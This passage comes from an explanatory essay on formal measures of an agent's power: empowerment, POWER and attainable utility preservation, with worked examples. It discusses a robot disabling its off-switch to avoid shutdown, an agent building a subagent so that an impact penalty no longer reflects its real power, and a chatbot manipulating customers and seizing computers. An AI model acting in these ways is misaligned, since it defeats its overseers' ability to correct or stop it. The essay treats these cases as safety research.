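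Noise is harder to assign to either the environment or the agent. In a continuous world without noise, different actions usually have at least slightly different results, so empowerment is at its maximum everywhere. Jung and colleagues therefore add a little random noise, which they say can be read as limited precision of either the actions or the sensors. By the same logic, skill in carrying out actions, such as an archer's steady hand, can enter the formula as less noise and would raise empowerment. The formula does not include skill in choosing actions, such as picking good targets.

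Like POWER, empowerment therefore doesn't distinguish the chess novice from the grandmaster. A modeller could change this by counting only the differences between positions that each player would notice. The novice's empowerment would then probably be lower, because the model's sensors would include some of what players learn by practice.

In their 2014 paper, Salge and colleagues call the futures open to an agent "essentially a property of the environmental dynamics", because they don't depend on the agent's history. The same paper also requires a good measure to be sensitive to an agent's embodiment, and in its experiments, agents with different bodies build visibly different structures in a world of blocks. The two statements are compatible if "dynamics" means how the world responds to a particular body.

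### What feedback adds

The original definition is open-loop, meaning the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions in advance. In a closed-loop version, the agent can react to what it observes as it acts.

Suppose the wind blows a robot into one of two cells, X or Y, with equal probability. From X, the left action leads to a red cell and the right action to a green one. From Y, the colours are swapped. A robot that has to choose before the wind blows ends up in the red cell half the time whichever action it picks, so its open-loop empowerment over these two steps is 0. If it can see which cell it is in before choosing, it can reach either colour.

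Tiomkin and colleagues define process empowerment to cover such cases. They measure the mutual information between the final observation and everything before it, including the actions and intermediate observations, and take the maximum over policies that can respond to every observation. In this example, process empowerment is 1 bit.

Tiomkin and colleagues' main illustration is a grid in which a narrow bridge, three steps long, leads over water to a large open area. Wind sometimes pushes the robot into a random neighbouring cell, and falling into the water is fatal. Open-loop empowerment drops towards the middle of the bridge, so a robot that always moves to increase it stays on the near side. Process empowerment rises all the way across. Without wind the two versions are equal, because the actions alone determine every later state and observing those states adds nothing. In 2013, Salge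 and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios. Tiomkin and colleagues designed the windy bridge to bring out the difference, so it doesn't show how often feedback matters.

Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that process empowerment also counts the influence of the intermediate observations. Suppose that X now always leads to red and Y always leads to green, whatever the robot does. The robot controls nothing, but the cell the wind blew it into predicts the final colour perfectly, so process empowerment is still 1 bit. Part of process empowerment's advantage on the bridge could come from the wind in the same way. They suggest a purer version that excludes these observations from the measured information, but they don't yet have a comparable algorithm for it.

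An older closed-loop proposal, by Philippe Capdepuy, avoids the problem by using directed information. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) presents directed information as a sum with one term for each step. Each term is the information that the actions so far carry about the next observation, given the earlier observations. Once we know that the robot is in X, and that X always leads to red, its actions add no information.

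| Case | Open-loop, final cell only | Process empowerment | Directed information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of left and right depends on the cell | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Robot's actions have no effect | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |

For closed-loop empowerment, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues take the maximum of directed information over all policies that can use the history of states and actions. This maximum also doesn't depend on how the agent actually behaves. Covering a robot's cameras could lower its closed-loop empowerment, but if the cameras work and the robot ignores them, its closed-loop empowerment stays the same. Effective empowerment is a different quantity. It measures the information that an agent's actions carry under its own policy, and it can't exceed the capacity.

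### Turner's objections

Turner and colleagues argue that POWER captures control over the future better than open-loop empowerment does. They object that the horizon n is arbitrary and does not reflect the agent's discount rate. In the small room with the wall, the modeller's choice of n determines whether the centre is better than the corner or equal to it.

Letting n grow doesn't always remove the need to choose n, because empowerment may never converge. Suppose a robot must go from a hall to either a kitchen or a balcony, and from there back to the hall. Its empowerment in the hall is 1 bit when n is odd, because it can end up in either of two rooms, and 0 when n is even, because it always ends up back in the hall. By contrast, with uniform independent rewards, the hall's POWER converges to 7/12 as gamma approaches 1.

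Turner and colleagues also object that empowerment ignores choices made along the way. Suppose a robot enters a building, walks through one of two corridors, and then stays in one of two offices. In the first building, the left corridor leads only to the left office and the right corridor only to the right one. In the second, each corridor leads to both offices. After any number of steps from one up, the robot can be in either of two places, so empowerment is 1 bit in both buildings at every horizon. But only in the second building can the robot always choose both the corridor and the office it prefers. POWER is higher there. With a gamma of 0.5 and uniform independent rewards, it is 0.617 at the entrance of the first building and 0.667 at the entrance of the second.

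They concede that a different version of empowerment might handle these cases, perhaps one that measures the capacity from actions to whole trajectories, the sequences of states that an agent passes through. Process empowerment still depends only on the final observation, and without noise it equals the open-loop version. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a version that does measure the capacity to whole trajectories. In a deterministic world, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable trajectories. The first building allows two trajectories (1 bit) and the second allows four (2 bits), so the objection about choices along the way no longer applies.

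The trajectory version only partly repairs the missing limit. For the robot in the hall, it gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 bits for one to six steps. The value no longer jumps up and down, but it grows without bound. Dividing by the number of steps makes it settle at half a bit per step, but also makes the two office buildings look alike in the long run, because 1 bit and 2 bits both approach zero when divided by ever more steps. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't divide, and report bits per window of a fixed length.

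The objection to an arbitrary horizon therefore still applies. The general definition by Abel and colleagues requires even more choices, since the modeller sets the start and end of one window for actions and another for observations. A possible remedy is to discount the terms of directed information as POWER discounts rewards. At a gamma of 0.5, with the same normalisation as POWER, the office buildings would get 0.5 and 0.75 bits. The modeller would then choose gamma instead of n, which is an improvement if the agent has a known discount rate but otherwise replaces one arbitrary number with another.

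Counting trajectories also has a drawback. On open ground, five steps with five possible actions at each step lead to 61 different positions along 3,125 different paths, so counting paths instead of positions raises empowerment from 5.93 to 11.61 bits. Most of the increase comes from different routes to the same positions. Those routes don't help a robot whose goals depend only on where it ends up, just as control over switches doesn't help if they serve none of its goals.

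## Attainable utility: how well an agent could do at other goals

Attainable utility is defined separately for each goal, whereas POWER averages over goals. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) uses the term as another name for an agent's optimal value for a given goal. Turner introduced the idea in a 2018 blog post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, and illustrated it with money. If a utility function counts the dollars an agent has, the attainable utility is how many more dollars the agent could get within a year by acting optimally.

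Turner wanted to use attainable utility to build capable agents that have limited impact on the world, even if nobody knows how to align their behaviour with human interests. A designer who tells a robot to cross a room, for example, may forget to mention the vase in its path. Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, lets the robot pursue its stated goal but subtracts a penalty when an action changes how well it could do at a set of auxiliary goals. These don't have to include the goal the designer should have specified. The hope is that a robot that stays able to pursue many goals will also stay able to pursue the right one once someone corrects it.

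### The penalty

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define the penalty in terms of action values. For an auxiliary goal i, Qi(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the best policy for goal i. One of the actions, written ∅, is to do nothing. The penalty for action a is a sum over all the auxiliary goals:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qi(s, a) − Qi(s, ∅)|

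The robot's reward for the action is its ordinary reward minus λ × PENALTY(s, a)/SCALE(s). The designer chooses λ, which sets how much the penalty matters. In the 2019 experiments, SCALE(s) is the sum of the values Qi(s, ∅), so multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten does not change the scaled penalty.

In a simple example, a robot stands next to a vase. It can knock the vase over, step around it or do nothing, and a broken vase stays broken. The two auxiliary goals are "keep", which gives a reward of 1 for every step at which the vase is whole, and "smash", which gives a reward of 1 for every step at which it is broken. With a gamma of 0.8, a reward of 1 at every step has a discounted total of 5.

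| Action | Value for "keep" | Value for "smash" | Penalty | Penalty / scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5.0 | 3.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Step around the vase | 5.0 | 3.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Knock the vase over | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 0.59 |

Most of the penalty comes from "keep", because the robot can't repair the vase. "Smash" adds only 0.8, since a robot that leaves the vase alone now can still break it one step later. With λ at 0.67, the default in the 2019 experiments, knocking the vase over lowers the robot's reward by 0.39, so the robot would do it only if the direct route gained it more than that.

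### Why gains count

Knocking the vase over lowers one value by 4 and raises the other by 0.8. In an average over goals, such as POWER, gains and losses partly cancel. The penalty adds up their absolute sizes, so it can be large even when POWER doesn't change. If a robot moves from one dead end to another, its POWER is 1/2 before and after, but the attainable value falls for every goal that rewards the first dead end more than the second and rises for every goal that rewards the second more.

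Turner and his co-authors had shutdown in mind when they penalised a robot for becoming more able to do things. Suppose someone will switch a robot off after two steps unless it disables its off-switch, and the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step at which the robot is on. At the second step, doing nothing is worth 1 and disabling the switch is worth 5, so disabling it brings a penalty of 4. If only losses counted, the robot could disable the switch without penalty. Because the penalty is the absolute value of the change, a robot that would otherwise stay on is also penalised for shutting itself down.

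The penalty doesn't deter the robot from disabling the switch at the first step. If the robot does nothing then, it can still disable the switch at the second step, so disabling and doing nothing are both worth 5 and the penalty is 0. (Turner and colleagues put the penalty at 1, but on their stated definitions the two values are equal.) To penalize early disabling, they compare longer sequences, called rollouts. Disabling the switch and then waiting leaves the robot on, with a value of 5, while waiting throughout leaves it off, with a value of 0. The penalty is now 5, but the robot needs a model that predicts several steps ahead.

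Comparing every action with doing nothing can also penalise a robot for cleaning up after itself. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the host Daniel Filan gave Turner an example from a paper by Victoria Krakovna. A robot opens the front door on its way out, and the wind will break things in the house unless the robot closes it. If the wind would break the vase at the next step, doing nothing is worth 1 for "keep" and 4 for "smash", while closing the door is worth 5 and 3.2. The penalty for closing the door is 4.8 before scaling, the same as for knocking the vase over. But the scale is now only 5, so the scaled penalty is 0.96, which is larger than the one for breaking the vase. Turner said that he didn't yet know a clean way to avoid such cases while keeping the benefits of the comparison.

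### Optimal values and learned values

In theory, the auxiliary values are those of an optimal policy for each auxiliary goal, so, as with POWER, two robots with the same interface next to the same vase have the same attainable utilities, however well they plan.

In the experiments, the agents had to learn these values. The 2019 agents used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of Qi(s, a) for every state and action. When the agent takes action a in state s, it moves the estimate towards the reward it receives plus gamma times the highest current estimate for any action in the state it reaches. The 2019 experiments used a learning rate of 1, so this sum replaced the old estimate.

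Suppose the robot next to the vase starts with estimates of 0. In each round, it tries every action once in every state, then updates all its estimates together.

| Round | "Keep": do nothing | "Keep": knock over | "Smash": do nothing | "Smash": knock over | Penalty for knocking over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
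| 5 | 3.36 | 1.00 | 1.56 | 2.36 | 3.16 |
| 10 | 4.46 | 1.00 | 2.66 | 3.46 | 4.26 |
| Optimal | 5.00 | 1.00 | 3.20 | 4.00 | 4.80 |

The robot's estimate of the value of doing nothing for "keep" climbs from 0 towards 5, although the vase, the robot's actions and the rewards stay the same. The estimate changes because each round takes in one more step of the future. After the first round it covers only the present step, and breaking the vase carries no penalty because the robot hasn't yet learned that an intact vase stays intact.

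This ignorance lasts longer in more patient agents, which have a higher gamma. The estimate reaches 90% of its optimal value in 11 rounds at a gamma of 0.8, but would take 575 rounds at 0.996, the default in 2019. Turner and his co-authors found that performance in one of their test worlds fell as gamma approached 1, because the auxiliary values took more experience to learn.

Q-learning estimates converge to the optimal values if the agent keeps exploring and lowers its learning rate suitably. Turner and colleagues prove that the penalty then converges too. The agent's ignorance is therefore temporary in principle, though training always stops at some point. The ignorance also needn't belong to the agent being penalized. Most of the agents in the 2019 comparison planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of their world, but took their auxiliary values from a separate Q-learner.

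In the 2020 experiments, the researchers trained a neural network on an auxiliary goal for a million steps, then froze it, so it could never learn what it had missed. They used its output as "a stand-in for the optimal" values. But they adapted the network from PPO, a standard algorithm for learning from reward, which ordinarily estimates how well its current policy does rather than how well the best policy would do. So the frozen values probably reflect what one particular learner could achieve after a million steps.

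### An agent that only gets better at planning

Suppose a robot's planning improves while its body, its surroundings and the auxiliary goals stay the same. If the auxiliary values are optimal values, they don't change, because each is a maximum over all policies.

If the values are learned, they may well rise, and by its own estimates the robot has gained attainable utility. The formula doesn't penalize this gain, because it compares two actions using the same set of estimates rather than comparing new estimates with old ones. Between rounds 2 and 10 in the table, both values for "smash" rise by 2.66, so the difference between them stays at 0.8. For "keep", the value of doing nothing increasingly exceeds the value of knocking the vase over, so the penalty for knocking it over grows and the robot becomes more careful with the vase as it learns.

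An action that leads to better planning is a harder case, because *Towards a New Impact Measure* defines attainable utility as the best result that any choice of actions could achieve, according to the agent's model. If a robot installs a better planning program and keeps the same actions and the same model, that best result was already available to it, so installing the program has the same auxiliary values as standing still for a step, and the penalty is 0. The program would affect the penalty only if it changed something else, for instance by letting the robot act faster or predict the world differently. Yet in the same post, Turner counts it as a large impact if an agent derives and implements powerful, widely applicable optimisation algorithms, since these help with almost every goal. He also hoped that the penalty would remove the incentive for self-improvement.

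The result would be different if the auxiliary values measured what the robot would actually achieve. Suppose it would obtain 2 at some goal with its old program and 4 with the new one, while the optimal value is 5 in either case. The difference is 0 with optimal values and 2 with realised values. If realised values were used, the absolute-value penalty would discourage the robot from improving its planning as strongly as from damaging it by the same amount, whereas a penalty on losses alone would not penalise the improvement. Neither set of experiments tested this, because none of the agents had an action for upgrading its own planning.

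### The tests of 2019 and 2020

The 2019 tests used five small grid worlds, in which an agent could move in four directions or do nothing for up to 20 steps. The auxiliary goals were 30 reward functions that gave each state a random reward between 0 and 1. The Q-learner trained for 6,000 episodes and moved at random in the first 4,000. Turner and colleagues compared the full method, with planning and rollouts, with an ordinary learner that had no penalty, versions with one design choice changed, and relative reachability, an older method by Krakovna and colleagues that penalises an agent for making states harder to reach.

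| World | Side effect to avoid | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Ordinary learner |
| Damage | Bumping into a person who is pacing | Ordinary learner |
| Correction | Disabling the off-switch | Ordinary learner; no rollouts; losses only; comparison with the starting state; relative reachability |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then putting it back | Comparison with never having acted; relative reachability |
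| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Comparison with the starting state |

The full method achieved the best outcome in all five. The failures in Offset come from comparing the present with a world in which the agent never acted. In that world the vase has fallen off the belt, so the agent keeps being penalized for as long as the rescued vase is whole. It therefore does better by collecting its reward and putting the vase back.

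If λ is above 1, the agent never reaches the goal. Reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to 0, so the penalty equals the scale and the agent's net reward is 1 − λ.

Five random goals were enough to prevent side effects, even though none of them involved crates or people. Turner and his co-authors took this as evidence that the optimal values of different goals tend to rise and fall together. Turner said on AXRP that he had no formal explanation for this in 2019, and that the work on POWER began as an attempt to find one.

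The 2020 tests used SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of living cells grow and die by fixed rules. The agent earned reward for building grey cells in marked places or for removing red ones. The reward did not depend on the green cells, and the side-effect score measured how far their final arrangement differed from what it would have been without the agent. Turner and colleagues trained an encoder to compress what the agent saw into one number and used that number as the only auxiliary reward, because random rewards for single states would have been far too hard to learn in a world with billions of states. The results below compare PPO with and without the penalty.

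| Task | Side effects with the penalty | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Building, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Building, with more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Removing red cells | About 75% | About equal |

These are good results for a single goal that included no information about green cells, but the agents were tested in the same worlds they had trained in. A cruder penalty on every cell that differed from its starting state also led to fewer side effects in two of the tasks, but the agents received less reward. In worlds where the cells don't change by themselves, this penalty closely resembles the side-effect score.

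In 2019 more auxiliary goals had meant fewer side effects, but in SafeLife one goal unexpectedly worked better than four or eight, and the researchers could not say why. Encoding the screen as more than one number also usually led to more side effects. The resulting goals were harder to learn, so the researchers thought the learned values were probably poor. If so, the learner's limits affected how well the penalty worked, and no definition based on optimal values would show this.

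### Whose abilities, and through which actions

When a robot breaks a vase, the loss that matters is the robot's owner's, but the penalty measures the robot's abilities. Turner explained on AXRP that the reason is largely practical, since a designer knows which actions a robot has but would find it hard to write down a person's. The robot's abilities can stand in for the owner's as long as the owner can redirect the robot. The match is imperfect, since a robot might, for example, be able to drink more coffee per minute than its owner.

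*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) measures the effect on others directly. It adds to an agent's reward the value that others can expect to obtain after the agent has finished. The others are assumed to follow policies they already have, so this value can depend on what they would do as well as what they could do.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) lists three remaining limitations of attainable utility preservation. It requires computing optimal values for the auxiliary goals, gives no principled way to choose λ for a desired level of safety, and offers no formal guarantee about how often an agent will do something undesirable. The paper's own method keeps the sum of absolute differences but accepts any scoring function in place of the optimal values. This avoids computing optimal values, but the sum then measures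 attainable utility only if the chosen scores measure it.

Stuart Armstrong raised a different objection in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). An agent could pursue its goal by building a second agent. The penalty covers only what the first agent could achieve through its own actions, so the second could become very powerful while the first one's attainable utilities stay the same.

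In a reply to *Appendix*, the post with Armstrong's first example, Turner agreed that an agent can make the formal measure of its power stop reflecting its actual power. He called this the main open challenge for measures of impact. He still thought it plausible that someone could define an agent's own power in a way that prevents this, and he saw the problem as more about design choices than about specifying human values.

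## How the choice of states and actions changes the result

In Armstrong's example, the second agent escapes the penalty because the model doesn't count the second agent's actions as the first agent's own. To calculate a measure of power, someone first has to decide what counts as one state, what counts as one action, and where the agent ends and its environment begins. Each decision can change the result even if the physical situation stays the same.

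### Splitting an outcome

Suppose a robot has two buttons. The left one takes it to a garden and the right one to a library, and it stays wherever it goes. If each place's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the starting state has a POWER of 2/3 at every discount rate, because the larger of two such draws averages 2/3. Empowerment is 1 bit, because the buttons lead to two distinguishable results.

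Adding a third button that also leads to the garden changes neither number. POWER depends only on the set of visit distributions, and the new button adds nothing to that set. Empowerment is a maximum over all ways of assigning probabilities to the buttons, and the robot can split the probability it used to give to one garden button between the two. A measure calculated with all three buttons equally likely would drop to 0.92 bits.

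Now suppose the library has a red and a green reading room, and the modeller counts them as separate states with separate rewards. If the robot has a button for each room, it can choose among three places, which gives a POWER of 3/4 and an empowerment of log2 3 = 1.585 bits. The robot may already have had this choice in a model that treated the two rooms as one state.

If chance picks the reading room, the right button is worth the average of two draws, m. The garden's reward is below m with probability m, and the robot then goes to the library and gets m. Otherwise it goes to the garden, whose reward averages (1 + m)/2 in those cases. The robot's average for a given m is therefore:

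m × m + (1 − m) × (1 + m)/2 = (1 + m²)/2

The average of m² is the square of m's mean plus its variance. The mean is 1/2. A uniform draw has a variance of 1/12, and the average of two draws has half that, 1/24. The average of m² is therefore 1/4 + 1/24 = 7/24, so the POWER is (1 + 7/24)/2 = 31/48, or about 0.646. This is below 2/3 because an average of two draws is less often very high, and the robot gains from the library only when the library is the better option. Empowerment stays at 1 bit because the robot can reach either reading room only by pressing the right button.

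| Model | POWER | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Garden or library | 2/3 | 1 bit |
| Two buttons for the garden, one for the library | 2/3 | 1 bit |
| Two reading rooms, robot chooses | 3/4 | 1.585 bits |
| Two reading rooms, chance chooses | 31/48 | 1 bit |
| Two reading rooms that always have equal rewards, robot chooses | 2/3 | 1.585 bits |

The effect grows with the number of rooms. With nine reading rooms, POWER is 10/11 if the robot chooses the room and about 0.630 if the room is random. A sharper camera can therefore raise or lower a robot's POWER, depending on whether the robot controls the details the camera reveals. Better sensors can raise empowerment or leave it unchanged, but they can't lower it, because the robot could always ignore the extra detail.

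The last row of the table gives both rooms the same reward under every goal. This restores the original POWER but doesn't affect empowerment, which doesn't use goals. To return empowerment to 1 bit, the modeller has to assume that the robot's sensors can't tell the rooms apart. Attainable utility behaves like POWER here. A goal that rewards the library as a whole has the same value however finely the modeller divides the library. If the auxiliary goals instead give each state a random reward, as in the 2019 grid worlds, the result depends on the division.

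### A log of every action

A commenter called ofer objected to the theorems about POWER with an extreme case of splitting, which Turner quotes in a 2021 blog post, *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*. In the example, a student describes every action they take in a blog that no one reads, and the modeller includes the blog's contents in the state. Different sequences of actions then always lead to different states, because the blog differs. The diagram of states becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every point, and ofer concludes that all states have equal POWER.

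For example, suppose the agent in the small environment with the dead end has two actions in every state. Without a log, it has one possible future and a POWER of 1/2 in the dead end, and a POWER of 2/3 in either of the two right-hand states. With a log, two steps from the dead end or from a right-hand state can lead to four states. The four reached from the dead end differ only in what the log contains. If every state has its own independent reward, the agent can choose among as many futures in the dead end as in a right-hand state, and the difference in POWER disappears.

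Strictly, all states have equal POWER only if the log can grow forever, which requires infinitely many states. If the log fills up and the agent then stays where it is, POWER depends on how many more entries the log has room for. For a very patient agent with two actions, POWER is 1/2 when the log is full, 2/3 when it has room for one more entry and 4/5 when it has room for two. The objection still holds, because the states an agent chooses between at any moment all have room for the same number of entries.

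### Are encodings physical facts?

Turner once accepted that the theorems depend on subjective modelling choices, but he rejects this in the post. His example is the video game Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost ends the game. If the end of the game is modelled as one state, staying alive is optimal for most goals when gamma is near 1. If it were modelled as "5 googolplex" states, optimal policies would tend to have Pac-Man die immediately, because dying would offer so many choices.

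Turner argues that no one can simply assume this. A trained policy is a function that takes an input, such as a camera image or a game screen, and returns an action, such as a number sent to a motor. The designer's encoding of inputs and actions, together with how the world responds, determines the model. Saying that the game has 5 googolplex endings is therefore a claim about this encoding, and anyone can check it by looking at what the agent receives. For Pac-Man, Turner calls the claim "both falsifiable and false".

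Adam Shimi agreed with Turner's conclusion but thought the subjectivity had only moved to the choice of interface. A designer could encode Pac-Man with three states: the start, being caught, and living happily ever after. Surviving and dying would then be one state each, and with independent rewards both would have a POWER of 1/2. Shimi suggested that practical needs narrow the choice. An agent with only three states would play badly, and one with a log of every action would be needlessly complicated. He expected the models between these extremes to mostly agree about which actions seek power.

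Turner replied that an agent's interface is an empirical matter, though he didn't claim that every problem has a single correct interface. To predict what a future system will do, he would consider the encodings that designers might give it, choose a goal distribution for each, and apply the theorems. He thought it plausible that the choice of encoding would make little difference in practice.

Turner's argument is stronger for a particular machine, because the machine's inputs and outputs can be inspected. It helps less in comparing machines with different encodings. Suppose one robot's camera shows the library as a single place and another's shows two reading rooms. Both encodings are physical facts, but with independent rewards the second robot has more POWER in the same building. A person has no designer's specification, so anyone measuring human power has to choose one.

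Another of ofer's examples shows that a physical encoding can itself contain a log. A sales chatbot's state might be all the text that it and a customer have written so far. The question is whether the state still records what the chatbot writes after a customer closes the browser window.

Suppose the chatbot can send one of two messages at each turn, and the conversation lasts two turns. A rude first message makes the customer leave, while a polite one gets a predictable reply. If unread messages don't count, the rude message leads to a state with only one possible ending and a POWER of 1/2. The polite one leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3, because the chatbot can still choose between two endings. If unread messages do count, the chatbot can also choose between two endings after the customer leaves, so both states have a POWER of 2/3.

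Turner accepted this and saw no problem with it. If goals concern only the text, and nothing that happens can stop the chatbot from adding to it, then for most goals no first message is more useful than another. ofer replied that the example was meant to be about a chatbot rewarded for the money customers pay, in a world as complicated as ours. Such a chatbot might want to manipulate the customer, take over computers and prevent interference. Turner answered that this was one goal, whereas his claim was about most goals. The two were considering different populations of goals, and they couldn't determine which one to use by inspecting the chatbot's inputs.

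### Carrying the goals over

In his other reply, Turner agreed that a log can turn any environment into a tree, and that most goals defined over the tree don't favour staying alive. But he argued that anyone who adds a log to an existing model should also carry over the model's goal distribution. The original goals reward the agent for where it is, regardless of what the log contains, and the log doesn't affect where actions lead, so every optimal value stays the same. The dead end still has a POWER of 1/2, and the right-hand states still have 2/3.

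Assigning rewards independently to the states of the tree gives a very different set of goals, most of which depend on the contents of the log. For any sequence of actions, some goal rewards exactly that sequence. An agent with such a goal loses nothing by being stuck in a dead end, as long as it can still write to the log.

ofer asked why the log should get special treatment. The state of a room with a security camera includes the recordings, and these might also reveal everything a robot has done. More generally, the argument works whenever the complete history of actions can be inferred from the present state. According to ofer, this holds in any deterministic world whose laws can be run backwards, apart from cases where two actions have the same effect. Turner pointed out a difference. Once the robot has been destroyed, the camera has no more choices to record, whereas the imaginary log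 goes on recording them. For POWER to be equal everywhere, an agent's choices must keep leaving traces even after it has lost all other influence.

Carrying the goals over solves the mathematical problem, but the goals still reflect the original encoding. Someone who starts with the larger model has to decide which differences between states the goals should depend on, and the encoding was supposed to settle that. ofer proposed giving more weight to goals with short descriptions. Turner replied that POWER can be calculated for such a distribution, but doubted that it would obviously favour staying alive, since many goals that depend on the log are also simple to describe. They did not settle the point.

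A log of the agent's actions affects empowerment only if the agent's sensors show it. Empowerment is then the same in every state, as it is with any sensors that record every action.

### Seven switches and four rooms

The log is artificial, but agents can also have real control over things that are useless to them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct an example in which a person stands in a hub that contains a board of seven switches and is surrounded by four rooms. In each of three steps, the person can try to enter a room, try to flip a switch, or wait. The person has four possible goals, each of which is to enter a particular room. An assistant robot decides whether the rooms or the switches respond.

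If only the switches respond, the person has eight distinguishable actions at each step. Seven are flips and the eighth is doing nothing, which has the same effect as trying to enter a room. Over three steps this makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 trajectories, or 9 bits, but the person can't achieve any of the four goals.

If only the rooms respond, the person can enter any of the four at the first, second or third step and then stays inside. Including the option of waiting throughout, there are 13 trajectories, or about 3.70 bits. The person can attain every goal with certainty.

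A robot that tries to maximise the person's empowerment would therefore give them the switches. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this happens for any number of steps as long as there are more switches than rooms, and that the gap in bits can grow without limit. Their version of empowerment counts whole trajectories, but the robot's preference is the same if we count only final states. For example, three steps can produce 64 arrangements of the switches (6 bits) but only five final positions among the rooms and the hub (2.32 bits).

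POWER is also wrongly higher with the switches than with the rooms if every state has an independent reward. A very patient person with no time limit could reach and keep any of the 128 arrangements of the switches, so POWER is 128/129. With the rooms, there are five places to stay, so POWER is 5/6. If the only goals are the four the person might actually have, each giving a reward of 1 for every step in one room, POWER is 0 with the switches and 1 with the rooms.

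| Measure | Only the switches respond | Only the rooms respond |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, whole trajectories | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Empowerment, final state | 6 bits | 2.32 bits |
| POWER, independent rewards for all states | 0.992 | 0.833 |
| POWER, goals about rooms only | 0 | 1 |
| Goals the person can attain | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

A modeller could also correct empowerment by leaving the switches out of the state. The person would then have 0 bits when only the switches respond and 3.70 bits when only the rooms do. But the modeller would have to know in advance that the switches don't matter, and empowerment was meant to work without knowledge of goals.

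### Where the agent ends

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) examines where to draw the line between agent and environment, a choice that programmers often make without noticing. For example, programs that learn to play Atari video games usually shrink each screen before a neural network processes it. This step can belong to the environment, which then supplies small pictures, or to the agent, which then receives large pictures and discards some detail. The program runs identically in both cases, but the optimal values generally differ.

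Suppose a game shows a tiny arrow pointing to the winning button, with both directions equally likely, and shrinking the screen image erases the arrow. If the shrinking counts as part of the agent, the environment still shows the arrow, and the optimal policy always wins. If it counts as part of the environment, no policy can win more than half the time. The actual program chooses from the shrunken image, so it wins half the time under either description. Jiang notes that the average reward of a fixed policy, measured from the start of the game, doesn't depend on where the boundary between agent and environment is, but optimal values and optimal policies do.

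The choice of boundary can also make chance events predictable. A computer game usually gets its chance events from a pseudorandom number generator, a program that produces random-looking numbers by fixed rules. If the state includes the generator's inner workings, each action has only one possible result. In the library example, the robot would then know which reading room the right button leads to, and its POWER would be 2/3 instead of 31/48.

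Skills raise a similar problem. Suppose a safe has two buttons and opens after one particular sequence of ten presses, out of 1,024 possible. A puzzle printed on the door determines the sequence, and the robot has a program that solves such puzzles. The robot has one try. Its goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the safe is open, and gamma is 0.8.

The program could be part of the robot's planner. It could be a separate device that reads the puzzle, which the robot itself can't do, and takes one step to display the answer. Or the modeller could treat the whole practised routine as a single action, "open the safe", that takes one step. The optimal value of standing in front of the closed safe depends on this choice:

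| The program counts as | Value with the program | Value without it |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the planner | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| A separate device | 0.43 | 0.0005 |
| A single action | 4.00 | 0.54 |

In the first row, the program makes no difference because the maximum already includes the policy that presses the right buttons. In the second row, the robot has to guess without the device, and has one chance in 1,024 of success. In the third, the robot gains mainly because the safe opens nine steps sooner. If the modeller counted the ten presses that the routine takes, both values in that row would be 0.54. If the robot's sensors show only whether the safe is open, the added action also raises one-step empowerment from 0 bits with the two buttons to 1 bit.

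Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that the boundary is one of several choices behind any claim that something is an agent. They start from four conditions common in the literature: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that deciding whether a system meets each condition requires a further commitment, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame. For the boundary, they borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick may count as part of what the person acts and observes with. If it does, putting it down changes the person's interface. Otherwise, putting it down changes only the state of the environment.

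This argument is philosophical. The paper doesn't formally define a reference frame or offer a proof, and it leaves open how to choose a frame. One option is to follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that it makes sense to treat something as an agent when doing so is useful, for example for predicting its behaviour. By the same principle, an observer who wants to predict a skilled person's day would count a practised routine as one action, while a teacher who wants to find out where a beginner goes wrong would count it as many.

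*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this view makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. It proposes to look for agency in how a system processes information, and restricts genuine agency to the highest of three classes of processing. But a quantity can depend on a frame and still be objective once the frame is fixed. A train's speed is different for a passenger and for someone on the platform, yet each can calculate what the other would measure. The values in the table about the safe are objective in this sense, since everyone who accepts the same one of the three descriptions will get the same numbers. The objection is stronger against the claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary, because physics has exact rules for converting speeds between frames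 and no one has supplied such rules for agency.

### Other agents as part of the environment

Like the friends ordering pizza, the robot at the switches is part of someone else's environment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate the person's empowerment with the robot's policy included in the probabilities of each action's outcomes, so the robot's decision appears as a change in what the person's situation allows.

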